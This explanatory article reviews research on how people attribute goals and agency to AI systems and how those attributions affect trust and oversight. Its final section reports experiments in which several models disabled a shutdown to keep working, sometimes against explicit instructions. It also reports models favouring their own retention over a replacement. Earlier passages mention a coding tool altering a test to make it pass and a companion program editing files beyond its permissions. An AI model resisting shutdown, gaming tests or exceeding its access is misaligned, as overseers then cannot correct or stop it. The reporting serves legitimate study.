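# How people's attributions of agency to AI shape their oversight and trust

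## What it means to see an AI system as an agent

An agent, in philosophy and psychology, is something that acts in pursuit of goals. People and most animals are agents. Philosophers disagree about whether a chatbot or a program that writes software is one, but many users already talk as if it were, saying that the assistant "wanted" to help or "decided" to skip a step. Such talk is often, but not always, a sign of agency attribution, the judgement that a system has goals, intentions or choices of its own. This judgement is narrower than anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics of any kind, including a friendly manner or a gender. It also has little to do with the product name "AI agent", which companies use for a language model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out many steps with little or no human input between them.

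Whether people see an AI system as an agent matters for oversight, which means watching the system and being able and willing to correct, stop or overrule it. Someone who believes that a program has aims of its own might check its work more often, or might leave it to work unsupervised. They could also be slower to switch it off, or quicker to blame it for an accident. People can also see goals that a program lacks or miss goals that it has.

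### The intentional stance

Much of the discussion starts from *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971), in which the philosopher Daniel Dennett considers someone who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. The player could try to work out the move from the machine's electrical state and the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance, and it is hopeless in practice because there are far too many variables. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions, assuming that nothing breaks. By 1971, the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to do this. The remaining option is the intentional stance, in which the player works out which move would be best, given the rules and the goal of checkmate, and expects the computer to make it.

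Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) broke the procedure into steps. The observer decides to treat the system as a rational agent, then works out what it ought to believe and want, given its place in the world and its purpose. The observer then predicts that the system will act on those beliefs to further its goals. As a rule of thumb, Dennett suggested assuming that the system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available.

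Suppose a programmer asks a coding tool to make a failing test pass, a test being a short program that checks whether another program works. She assumes that the tool will choose sensible means to its goal, which she takes to be a passing test. It has opened the test file and the error message, so she credits it with beliefs about both, but not about yesterday's phone call with the client, which nobody typed in. She predicts that it will rewrite the faulty function and run the test again. She can also predict that if the function proves hard to repair, the tool may alter the test, because an altered test would pass too. Nobody could make that prediction by examining the billions of numbers inside the model, and the description "it predicts the next piece of text" is too vague to support it.

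*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), a paper on catching models that deceive, calls the intentional stance "often pragmatically helpful" but harder to apply to language models than to people or animals. A change in the surrounding text easily changes what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a part. A stray comment in the code that calls the test obsolete might therefore make the programmer's prediction wrong. Past success with the stance is also weak evidence that it will work in unfamiliar conditions, which matter a good deal to supervisors. *grokking the intentional stance*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that predictions for new kinds of situation need further assumptions about how the system works inside.

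### Predicting well and believing in a mind

For Dennett in 1971, taking the intentional stance was a practical choice. The same person could treat a chess computer as an opponent when playing it, as a design when improving its program and as a physical object when repairing it, without contradicting herself. The choice did not depend on whether the computer was conscious or had moral standing. People do much the same with simpler things. A driver can credit her car with an agenda, as Theriault and Young (2014) point out, and still accept that real mental states may require something like a brain.

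In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, the philosopher Henry Shevlin (2026) calls an attribution "ironic" when the speaker does not mean it literally, as with characters in a novel, and "unironic" when the speaker would stand by it on reflection. His clearest unironic case is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was conscious, looked for a lawyer to represent its interests and lost his job. Few people would take such risks over a claim they did not mean literally. Many users fall somewhere in between and may not know how seriously they mean what they say. A remark such as "it wants to pass the tests" is therefore poor evidence of what the speaker believes.

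Writers disagree about what would make a sincere attribution of agency correct. In 1981 Dennett went well beyond his earlier position and argued that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. He excluded a lectern because "predicting" that it will stay put because it wants to gives us no predictive power that we lacked before. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps the test but treats it as a source of evidence. If a system is best explained as an agent, that is evidence that it really is one, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. Shevlin similarly leans towards the view that language models have limited, graded beliefs and desires, and asks what else would explain why the predictions succeed. When an actor plays an angry man, the actor's own intentions explain the performance,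 but a model that merely plays a part has no such actor behind it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, are more sceptical. They find no strong evidence that current systems have genuine intentions, and they point out that the usefulness of intentional vocabulary is not such evidence.

People can oversee an AI system without settling whether it has a mind. A coding tool that rewrites tests to pass them does the same damage either way. A supervisor needs to know how goal-directed the system is, meaning the degree to which its behaviour is organised around reaching some outcome. Researchers can test for that by changing the instructions or the obstacles and watching what the system does.

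### How little it takes

People see intentions on very slight evidence. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made a silent film of about two and a half minutes. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all of cardboard, move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. According to Gordon and Hobbs (2017), 114 undergraduate women at Smith College saw the film in three groups. Heider and Simmel told one group to interpret the movements as the actions of persons, so its answers are weak evidence of what people do unprompted. They told another group only to write down what happened. Nearly everyone in that group described living beings that chased, fought and fled, and only one woman described the film almost entirely in geometric terms.

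Freire and colleagues trace a popular explanation of why people over-attribute agency to Justin Barrett, who studied the psychology of religion. An ancestor who mistook a rustling bush for a predator lost little, but one who failed to notice a predator could be killed. On this account, people inherited a tendency to detect agents that errs towards false alarms. The explanation is plausible, but it gives no reason to think that false alarms do as little harm when people are judging software with access to a company's files.

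Language is a stronger cue to agency than motion. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a chatbot that picked out keywords in users' messages and turned their statements into questions. Users still credited it with understanding, and the tendency to see more understanding or empathy in a program than its mechanism justifies is still called the "ELIZA effect". The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, whom Freire and colleagues discuss, hold that the impression soon fades with ELIZA but survives long conversations with a modern language model. This may be because the attribution is more justified for newer systems or because they produce a more durable illusion, and the impression alone does not show which.

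Experiments from the 1990s suggest that people can treat a machine socially without believing it is a person. In work known as "computers are social actors", Clifford Nass and his colleagues showed that users apply social rules to desktop computers. In one study, people rated a computer more kindly when that same computer asked for the ratings than when a different one did. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, called such responses mindless because participants agreed that computers are not people and do not warrant such treatment. The effect may have weakened, since people no longer reacted to desktop computers in the same way when researchers repeated early experiments of this kind some thirty years later. The older findings still show that researchers studying agency attribution cannot take considerate behaviour towards a machine as proof that the person sees a mind in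 it.

### What people attribute when they see a mind

Psychologists call the attribution of mental capacities to something "mind perception". In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked whether people do this on a single scale, from less mind to more. They collected 2,399 completed online surveys about thirteen characters, including a baby, a dog, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God and a robot called Kismet. Each survey presented the characters in 78 pairs and usually asked which was more capable of something, such as feeling pain or making plans. The answers fell along two dimensions, which Gray and colleagues named Experience (capacities such as hunger, fear, pain and pleasure) and Agency (capacities such as self-control, morality, memory and planning). God scored high in Agency and low in Experience. Kismet had moderate Agency and low Experience, as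 *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) summarises the result, and the dog had high Experience and low Agency.

Experience and Agency are not entirely separate. *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception* reports factor loadings, which measure how closely each capacity tracks each dimension. Consciousness scored 0.71 on Experience and 0.69 on Agency. The robot was also an odd forerunner of today's systems, since it had a face and a gaze but could only babble.

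Agency on this scale covers more than pursuing goals. It also includes self-control and telling right from wrong, which is why a dog scores low although it clearly pursues goals. Intelligence, by contrast, is the ability to do difficult mental work well. A translation program may be excellent at its task with hardly anything one would call a goal, and a thermostat brings a room to a target temperature with no intelligence to speak of. Researchers do not use these labels consistently. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) divides what people attribute to AI into experience and "intelligence", and counts planning as part of intelligence, whereas Gray and colleagues put it under Agency.

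Moral responsibility requires more than any of these. List sets three conditions for free will, which many regard as a precondition of responsibility: the system must act on goals and beliefs, it must have alternatives to choose from, and what it does must depend on its own goals and beliefs. People do tie responsibility to perceived agency. In the 2007 study, characters rated higher in Agency were also judged more deserving of punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82, against 0.22 for Experience). Reluctance to harm a character correlated more with Experience (0.85, against 0.26 for Agency). But these correlations are across thirteen characters, ten of them living people or animals, so they do not show that a person who sees more agency in a particular chatbot will blame it more.

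People who see an AI system as autonomous also tend to see it as able to feel, and vice versa. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, described an imaginary assistant called Corion to 2,702 adults in four experiments. In one, participants who read that Corion could switch itself on and change its own goals rated its capacity to feel about 30 points higher out of 100 than those who read that it could not. In another, describing Corion as having feelings raised ratings of its autonomy by about 37 points. A company that advertises an assistant's independence may therefore unintentionally suggest to customers that it can feel. However, participants only read about Corion and did not have to supervise it.

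### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, and researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. Reliance is behavior, such as taking a system's advice or leaving its output unchecked. The two don't always match. A developer may say in a survey that she doubts her coding tool and still accept its changes unread, while a colleague who trusts it completely may read every line because his employer requires it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a form of reliance. The workshop paper's warning that seeing mental states in AI "might foster overreliance" is a claim about how an attribution affects behavior, so only a study that observes behavior can confirm it.

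Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. An attribution is calibrated when it matches how far the system's behaviour is in fact goal-directed, which gives four combinations:

| | The system pursues goals | The system does not pursue goals |
|---|---|---|
| **The person sees goals** | Calibrated: the supervisor looks out for ways round the rules and limits access accordingly. | Over-attribution: the supervisor looks for motives, or relies on good intentions, and overlooks plain errors. |
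| **The person sees no goals** | Under-attribution: the supervisor dismisses a workaround as a glitch and leaves the system free to repeat it. | Calibrated: the supervisor tests and repairs the system as a faulty tool. |

The table simplifies, because goal-directedness comes in degrees and the same model may pursue an outcome persistently in one task and drift off course in another. A person can also be right that a system has a goal but wrong about what the goal is, for example by mistaking a persistent attempt to finish a task for a wish to survive.

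The design of an AI system can affect the behaviour of the person in charge of it through several steps. A cue, such as a human voice or a stated plan, prompts her to attribute agency to the system. That attribution changes how much she trusts the system or, after a harm, how she assigns blame. Trust or blame then affects whether she delegates a task, with or without supervision, and whether she checks the result or presses the off switch. Any of these steps may fail to occur. The computer users of the 1990s who were polite to their machines, for example, responded to cues without sincerely attributing agency to the machines. An experiment that gives a chatbot a warmer voice and then asks people whether it has intentions tests only the step from cue to attribution. Researchers would have to observe people checking the chatbot's work to learn whether the warmer voice also makes them check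 it less.

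## Human-like chatbots tested across countries

People see an AI system as an agent partly because of what it does and partly because of how it talks or how others describe it. Researchers have studied at least four kinds of cues, and some are much more closely related than others to whether the system pursues goals.

| Cue | Example | Relation to the system's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Manner of speech | A chatbot uses emojis and a warm tone | Very little, since a developer can change the tone with a few lines of instructions |
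| Described role | A film presents language models as companions | None by itself, since anyone can give the same system a different label |
| Type of task | A user asks for moral advice instead of computer code | Indirect, since some tasks give the system a definite outcome to reach |
| Autonomous action | A companion program searches the web while its user is away | The closest, if the system selects the action itself and persists when something gets in the way |

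Most of the experiments vary how a chatbot talks or how somebody describes it, probably because both are easy to change. They also tend to measure anthropomorphism in general, with few questions about goals or intentions.

### Small talk in ten countries

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports the widest test of a chatbot's manner. In the first of its two studies, 1,100 people chatted in their own language for about four minutes with GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, about harmless subjects such as food. Two hundred participants lived in the United States, and a hundred lived in each of Germany, Japan, South Korea, India, Indonesia, Nigeria, Egypt, Mexico and Brazil. Everyone knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the researchers had instructed it not to claim a body or emotions.

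Even so, almost 68% called it somewhat or completely humanlike. On other scales, 90% rated it as intelligent, 78% as empathetic and 75% as conscious. Other surveys have also found that people ascribe some consciousness to AI systems, but few participants in this study seem to have had consciousness in mind until the questionnaire raised it. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. People wrote about how well the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The percentages for these written answers are rough, because a language model sorted them and the two people who labelled a sample to check the sorting often disagreed.

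Ratings also differed by country. On a scale from 1 (completely machine-like) to 5 (completely humanlike), the average was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Countries culturally further from the United States tended to give higher ratings, but with only ten countries, this pattern could easily be due to chance. People in different countries may also use rating scales differently, so the gap is weak evidence that Mexicans, for example, see chatbots as more humanlike than Germans do.

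None of the ten rating questions covered whether the chatbot had goals or intentions, so the study is good evidence that people readily find a chatbot humanlike, but only indirect evidence that they see it as an agent.

### More humanlike but no more trusted

The second study tested cause and effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues recruited 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil, and randomly gave each of them one of four versions of the chatbot. The versions differed in two respects:

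- **Presentation.** The humanlike presentation had a human emoji, a local first name ("Alex" in English), informal language, and replies of varying speed and length. The plain one had a robot emoji and answered quickly in a neutral, even style.
- **Sociability.** The sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

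All four versions ran on GPT-4o, so the underlying model was the same however humanlike people found it. The sociable version had instructions to build a relationship, which is a goal of sorts, but nobody tested how persistently it pursued it.

The version with both changes scored 0.39 points higher on the five-point humanlike scale than the version with neither. Presentation alone added 0.20 points and sociability alone added 0.18. Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not change significantly. The version with both changes raised the humanlike rating significantly in Brazil, Germany and the United States but not in Egypt, India or Japan, although the paper's abstract describes the rise in anthropomorphism as reliable across all the countries.

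The researchers measured engagement by the number and length of users' messages, and by asking whether people had enjoyed the chat, would use the system again or could see it as a friend. People who chatted with the fully humanlike version sent more messages, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals typically differ). This doesn't necessarily mean they saw more of a mind in it. The sociable chatbot asked questions, which invite answers, and wrote more itself, which may have led users to write more back.

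The researchers measured trust with direct questions and a game played for real money. Each player received 100 points, convertible into a cash bonus, and chose how many to send to the AI. The researchers tripled whatever the player sent, and the AI then decided how much to return. A player who sent 40 points, for example, gave the AI 120 and could get back any amount from 0 to 120. Players sent practically the same amount to the most and the least humanlike versions, and further tests ruled out a difference larger than a fifth of a standard deviation. Overall, answers to the direct questions showed no significant rise in trust either.

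This result is limited evidence about agency because the rules of the game described the AI to every player as motivated to maximise its own points. All players therefore had an explicit reason to see a selfish goal in the AI, whichever version they had chatted with. The result shows that a friendly manner does not make people entrust more money to such a partner, but it cannot show whether people who see a goal in an AI trust it differently from people who see none.

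People's trust in the chatbot did not change when it seemed more human. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that this is because people trust an AI system when they think it is capable and shares their aims. The humanlike design changed neither how competent the chatbot seemed nor how closely people thought its values matched their own. The explanation fits these ratings, but the experiment did not vary competence and so could not test it.

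The results for individual countries are harder to explain. In Brazil, the humanlike versions made people more eager to use the system again, more likely to see it as a friend and more likely to say they trusted it when asked directly. In Japan, the version with a humanlike presentation but a factual style lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users are familiar with humanlike machines, expect more of them and notice when the effect is false. Another possibility is that a human face and name clash with impersonal conversation. Neither explanation has been tested. Seeing the chatbot as more humanlike is unlikely to have caused the Japanese reaction, because the design did not significantly raise ratings of how humanlike it seemed in Japan.

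The country differences may also be partly noise. Each version had only about a hundred users per country, enough to detect fairly large effects but not small ones. The country analysis makes 108 comparisons, testing three versions against the plain one on six outcomes in six countries. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of those would look significant even if the design had no effect anywhere. The researchers call this part exploratory. There is good evidence that humanlike design does not raise trust everywhere, but the findings that it raises trust in Brazil and lowers it in Japan need to be replicated with larger samples.

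### Warmth, competence and empathy

A smaller experiment, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), did vary competence. Its 115 participants, most of them young adults in Los Angeles, each completed 18 interactions with Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, instructions to the chatbot set its warmth and its competence at a minimal, medium or maximal level. For the rest, the instructions varied cognitive empathy (working out what someone else thinks or feels) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every second interaction.

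Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised how human-like the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, while competence had no detectable effect on it. Competence raised trust by 2.3 points, compared with only 0.6 for warmth. This supports the explanation that trust scores stayed flat in the six-country study because the design made the chatbot friendlier without making it seem more capable.

Most of the gain from warmth came between the minimal and medium levels, so making an already friendly chatbot friendlier may achieve little. The effects were also larger than in the six-country study, perhaps because each participant went through nine combinations in turn and could easily notice the differences.

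The findings on empathy are less secure. Instructions to show cognitive empathy (perspective-taking) and instructions to share feelings each raised the chatbot's human-likeness by 0.4 to 0.5 points, but only cognitive empathy raised trust, also by about half a point. Participants did not separate the two kinds of empathy well. The instructions to share feelings raised ratings of the chatbot's perspective-taking by 0.46 points, more than the 0.31 points from the cognitive-empathy instructions. The cognitive-empathy instructions also made the chatbot seem more competent, by 0.8 points, which alone might account for the extra trust.

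*Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) compared eight designs of a chatbot that gave investment advice and also found that writing in a human style raised perceived human-likeness more than a human name or photograph did. But the design explained only 1.6% of the variation in people's ratings.

The weak link between competence and human-likeness matters for the study of agency because a system needs some competence to pursue an outcome effectively, but it does not need warmth. A capable program with an impersonal style, such as many coding tools, might score low on human-likeness however persistently it pursued its task. Researchers who ask only how human a system seems could therefore miss cases in which people fail to notice that a system is pursuing a goal.

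### Presenting language models as companions

The way others describe a system can affect what people attribute to it before they use it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 470 American adults who had no special knowledge of AI. Participants watched either no film or one of three films, each under five minutes long. The films followed Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text, another presented them as tools and described what they are good for, and the third presented them as possible companions with agency and intentions. All three films had the same narrator, introduction and account of how models learn from data.

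All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much language models have each of 40 mental capacities. Those who had seen the companion film gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the film, for which some viewers may have just repeated what they had heard.

Whether the film raised perceived agency or only perceived experience depends on how one groups the capacities. Chen and colleagues grouped them statistically, by how people's ratings varied together, and labelled the groups "cognitive", "emotional" and "physiological". The companion film raised the cognitive average from 4.47 to 5.00 and the emotional average from 1.62 to 2.15, and left the physiological average unchanged. The labels are misleading here because the "emotional" group included having intentions and free will,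 which belong to agency.

The follow-up study, conducted nine months later with 604 new participants, provides clearer evidence. It used ten of the capacities. The five from the "emotional" group were free will, thoughts, intentions, beliefs and self-awareness, none of which is a feeling such as pain or joy. The companion film again raised people's ratings overall, and the researchers found no sign that its effect had changed since the first study. The film therefore seems to have raised attributions of agency too, though these were low, averaging only about 2.2 out of 7 across those five capacities. Most participants still doubted that language models have intentions, but slightly less so after the film.

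The change in belief did not carry over to behaviour. In the follow-up, participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether one can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, after reading an answer from a fictional model called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. People who had seen the companion film gave the same answer as Theta 77% of the time, compared with 76% for people who had seen no film, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The machine film reduced agreement only with the self-contradictory answers. Its viewers agreed with 57% of those, compared with 62% across all groups. In the first study, viewers of the companion film reported less trust in the output of language models than viewers of the tool film did (4.3 against 4.8 out of 7).

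Companion viewers who rated Theta after reading its unreliable answers gave it lower cognitive scores than those who rated it beforehand. Their scores for intentions, beliefs and the like were no lower. People may therefore learn from a system's mistakes that it is less able than they thought without changing their view of whether it wants anything.

Describing a product in human terms also seems to have little general effect on trust. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people, mostly in South Africa and Britain, to choose between fictional products presented in pairs. One description in each pair used human terms, such as saying that the product chooses or monitors things, and the other avoided them. People were no more likely overall to trust the products described in human terms, although the result varied with the type of product.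 Participants never used the products, so the study measured how much they said they trusted them, not how much they relied on them.

### Moral questions and computer code

The same chatbot can seem more or less like a mind depending on the task. *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains* (Hüholt, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Karlsruhe, includes a study, written with three co-authors, in which 179 students each completed four tasks with the help of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. People in an earlier test had rated two of the tasks, coding and searching for information, as computer-like, and the other two, discussing a moral question and discussing mental health, as humanlike. Students had to send at least six messages per task, and the researchers did not tell the model how to behave.

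On the humanlike tasks, students' ratings of the chatbot's experience rose by 0.30 points and those of its agency by 0.13, while trust fell by 0.16. Students who perceived more agency in the chatbot on these tasks also tended to trust it more, which offset part of the fall. The same held for experience, though that result was borderline. The task itself, rather than students' perception of a mind in the chatbot, seems to have lowered trust. Hüholt attributes this to scepticism about machines doing such work. Some students may also have judged, perhaps rightly, that GPT-3.5 was less helpful with moral questions than with code.

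The chatbot also used more emotional words and fewer analytical ones in the humanlike tasks, but the extra emotional words did not explain why students credited it with more experience. People's expectations about a task seem to affect what they see in the system, whatever its wording.

Kadambi and colleagues also found that human-likeness rose when people discussed relationships or a healthy lifestyle instead of biology or history, but they found no drop in trust. Their test was weaker in one respect, because each participant discussed only one topic, whereas every student in Karlsruhe did all four tasks.

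A coding task usually has a definite outcome to reach, such as a program that runs, while a conversation about a moral dilemma often has none. Yet the students saw slightly more agency in the chatbot during the moral and mental-health discussions. A supervisor who relies on such impressions may look for goals in those discussions when they are more likely to be found in coding tasks.

### Acting without being asked

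*Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that most research on trust concerns systems that recommend or inform, rather than systems that act on their own initiative. When a system sends an email or changes a file, its user also has to judge whether it should have acted.

Some experiments only describe an AI acting autonomously. In three experiments, Pauketat and colleagues varied whether they described an imaginary assistant, Corion, as independent. In all three, people also saw AI as slightly more harmful when Corion was described as independent, but their support for banning advanced AI did not increase.

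In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked to a chatbot called Day, and some felt it was pushing the conversation forward. Half of the participants deliberately tested what it could do, including one who told it "I love you" to see whether it had human traits. Leading a conversation is a modest form of initiative, but it prompted people to investigate.

The closest evidence comes from people whose companion programs act while they are away. Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, interviewed ten women who had built or modified such programs, nine of whom described theirs as a romantic partner. One had set a timer that periodically woke her companion and let it use the web. Once, it looked up a school she had mentioned regretting not attending. She knew the waking was programmed, but said that "what he wanted to do was something he decided at that moment". The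 interviewees tended to see autonomy in the choices that their own settings left to the model.

A chatbot's behavior is better evidence of its goals than its tone, but it can still mislead. Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source programs, four of them companions. One companion program sends whatever the model writes to the user's phone unless the model produces a specific marker for taking no action. A message from it may look like a wish to talk when sending messages is just the default. Another program's code checks whether the user has been active recently before it delivers anything, so its silence may look like tact when the model had proposed a message. Users cannot tell from the conversation which arrangement a program uses.

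A single web search is also weak evidence that the companion has a lasting goal, since nobody blocked the search to see whether the companion would find another way. Feng and colleagues did not run the programs whose code they read, and they relied on the interviewees' accounts of the companions. The interviews also cannot show how common the reaction is, because the sample was ten women recruited through one social media platform, nearly all in romantic relationships with their companions.

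The interviews link the impression of autonomy to decisions about oversight. One woman deleted much of her written instructions after her companion objected that they were too controlling. The woman with the timer connected an email account partly so her companion could write to pen pals, who were real people, without her reading the letters. A third woman, who said her companion felt like a being with a soul, found that it had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection. She changed its permissions so it could read files but not edit them.

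## Models that avoid shutdown: survival drive or unfinished task?

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, tested how language models respond to an obstacle by telling them, partway through a task, that the machine they were working on was about to shut down. Some of the models disabled the shutdown and carried on with the task.

The headline of Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* suggested that such models might be developing a "survival drive". Palisade thought they were more likely trying to finish their work, and researchers at Google DeepMind blamed unclear instructions. All three descriptions fit the original behaviour, so the dispute is a good case for asking how anyone could tell whether an attribution of goals is correct. Because the experiments studied models and not the people who use them, they can show whether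 an attribution is calibrated, but not how it affects people's trust or oversight.

### Thirteen models and a shutdown notice

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports Palisade's results from more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model had to solve a series of simple maths problems and ran a command to get the next one. Partway through, it saw a notice that the next request would trigger a shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

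In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) reviews how often the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted shutdown. With no instruction about how to treat a shutdown, they resisted in 88% to 95% of trials. Thorstad does not find this surprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think a shutdown would do anything except interrupt it.

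The results with clearer instructions are harder to dismiss. When the user's message included an instruction to allow a shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when it was also told that this applied even if the task was unfinished, and to 2% only when it was told that the instruction "should take priority over literally any other instruction."

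Schlatter and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, a standing text that the model receives before the user's message. Developers usually expect instructions in the system prompt to carry more weight.

Some models interfered with shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Live Science reports that Grok 4's rate rose from 93% to 97% after Palisade tightened the wording, which seems to contradict the fall to 2%. Where the instruction appeared probably explains the difference, since the lower figures come from trials that put it in the user's message.

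The thirteen models varied widely, and Thorstad argues that most of the results for models other than Grok 4 could count as evidence against widespread resistance. He also notes that this is one study of one task, in which continuing to work did no significant harm. Palisade Research has since demonstrated shutdown resistance on a robot. In February 2026 it reported that in simulated trials, explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance but did not eliminate it.

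### Google DeepMind's reply

Google DeepMind's interpretability team built its own version of the experiment and ran it mainly on the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade's, counting a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A model that first tried to submit its answers early or save its work failed, even if it didn't interfere with the shutdown. By this standard, Gemini complied in 7% of 1,000 runs when it had no advance warning, and in 84% when the user's message had told it to allow a shutdown.

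The team then read the reasoning that Gemini wrote out before acting. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, it wrote that it needed to complete its main task, or at least keep its progress. The user had asked for answers, and a shutdown would prevent Gemini from submitting them. Gemini also often wrote that the notice might be part of the challenge. It raised this possibility in 33% of the failures without a warning, and in 89% of the much smaller number of failures with one.

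A model's written reasoning may leave out part of what drives its behaviour, so the team also changed the instructions. They told the model that allowing the shutdown took precedence over everything else, and that it should comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. Gemini then complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in another 1,000 runs when the team added that a newer model would replace it and that nothing of it would remain on the machine. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs with each version of the instructions.

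In a further test, the team restored the original wording but sent the shutdown instruction only after the model had submitted its answers. All three models complied every time. The team concluded that the original behaviour came from conflicting instructions and pointed to a risk of accidents more than to a model with its own agenda.

These perfect scores do not rule out resistance. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. The team also accepted that resistance might return if the experiment were modified.

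Palisade's researchers answered that they had never claimed the models had a survival drive. Their preferred explanation, quoted in Live Science, is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, may teach some models to put completing tasks ahead of carefully following instructions. They had listed survival behaviour as a possible cause, but said it could not be the whole explanation. Palisade Research's *Help keep AI under human control* (2025) likewise describes models that "go hard" at tasks and are therefore less interruptible.

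Palisade and the DeepMind team agree on much of this, but Palisade disputes that clear wording always removes the behaviour. Grok 4, which the DeepMind team did not test, still resisted shutdown in 2% of trials when the strongest instruction was in the user's message. When the DeepMind team tried Palisade's wording in its own experiment, that wording worked less well than the team's, perhaps partly because the team's message also told the model how to comply. Thorstad stresses this difference.

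### What the results rule out

The competing explanations make different predictions once the researchers change the timing of the shutdown or the priority of the instructions:

| What matters most to the model | Shutdown comes after the task | Message gives shutdown clear priority |
|---|---|---|
| Staying on | Resists | Resists |
| Finishing the task | Complies | Resists |
| Following instructions, which conflicted in the original test | Complies | Complies |

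Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini complied in both situations. This is strong evidence that, at least in this environment, neither a survival drive nor a drive to finish the task overrides their instructions. The models could still have a mild preference for staying on that a clear instruction outweighs. They may also have suspected a test and behaved differently than they would in a real shutdown.

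Grok 4 doesn't fit neatly into any of the three rows. It resisted in 67% of trials even after the user had told it to allow a shutdown with the task unfinished, so conflicting instructions don't explain those trials well. But its resistance nearly disappeared under the strongest wording, which we wouldn't expect if it had an overriding drive of any kind. A strong but limited tendency to put the task first explains these results better. Testing whether Grok 4 also resists a shutdown that comes after the task is finished would help distinguish this tendency from a limited preference for staying on.

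A model that resists shutdown only to finish a task can still be dangerous. Thorstad sets out a well-known argument for this, called instrumental convergence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and others developed. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it keeps running. It may therefore avoid shutdown even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake.

Thorstad objects that an agent can have several goals, including respect for what people want, and that the argument does not establish which one the agent will act on. The shutdown experiments illustrate this, since the maths problems gave the models a reason to keep running and a clear instruction usually gave them a stronger reason to stop. But a model that obeys may still have treated the shutdown as an obstacle and given the instruction more weight. An operator who relies on wording alone would have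 to foresee every situation in which a task might conflict with a stop command.

### Tests without an unfinished task

Other researchers have looked for self-preservation when a model has no work to complete. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models whether a slightly better AI system should replace one already in use. Each model judged the same 1,000 scenarios twice, once as the existing system and once as its replacement. The two systems' test scores were the same both times, so a consistent model would give the same recommendation.

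Many models changed their recommendation depending on which system they played. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the existing system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the replacement. The rate ranged from 3.5% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast that does not reason before answering. Thirteen of the 23 models exceeded 40%. Models playing the existing system often cited switching costs that the scenario had not mentioned, but dismissed the same costs as negligible when playing the replacement. The inconsistency was greatest when the new system was less than two percentage points better.

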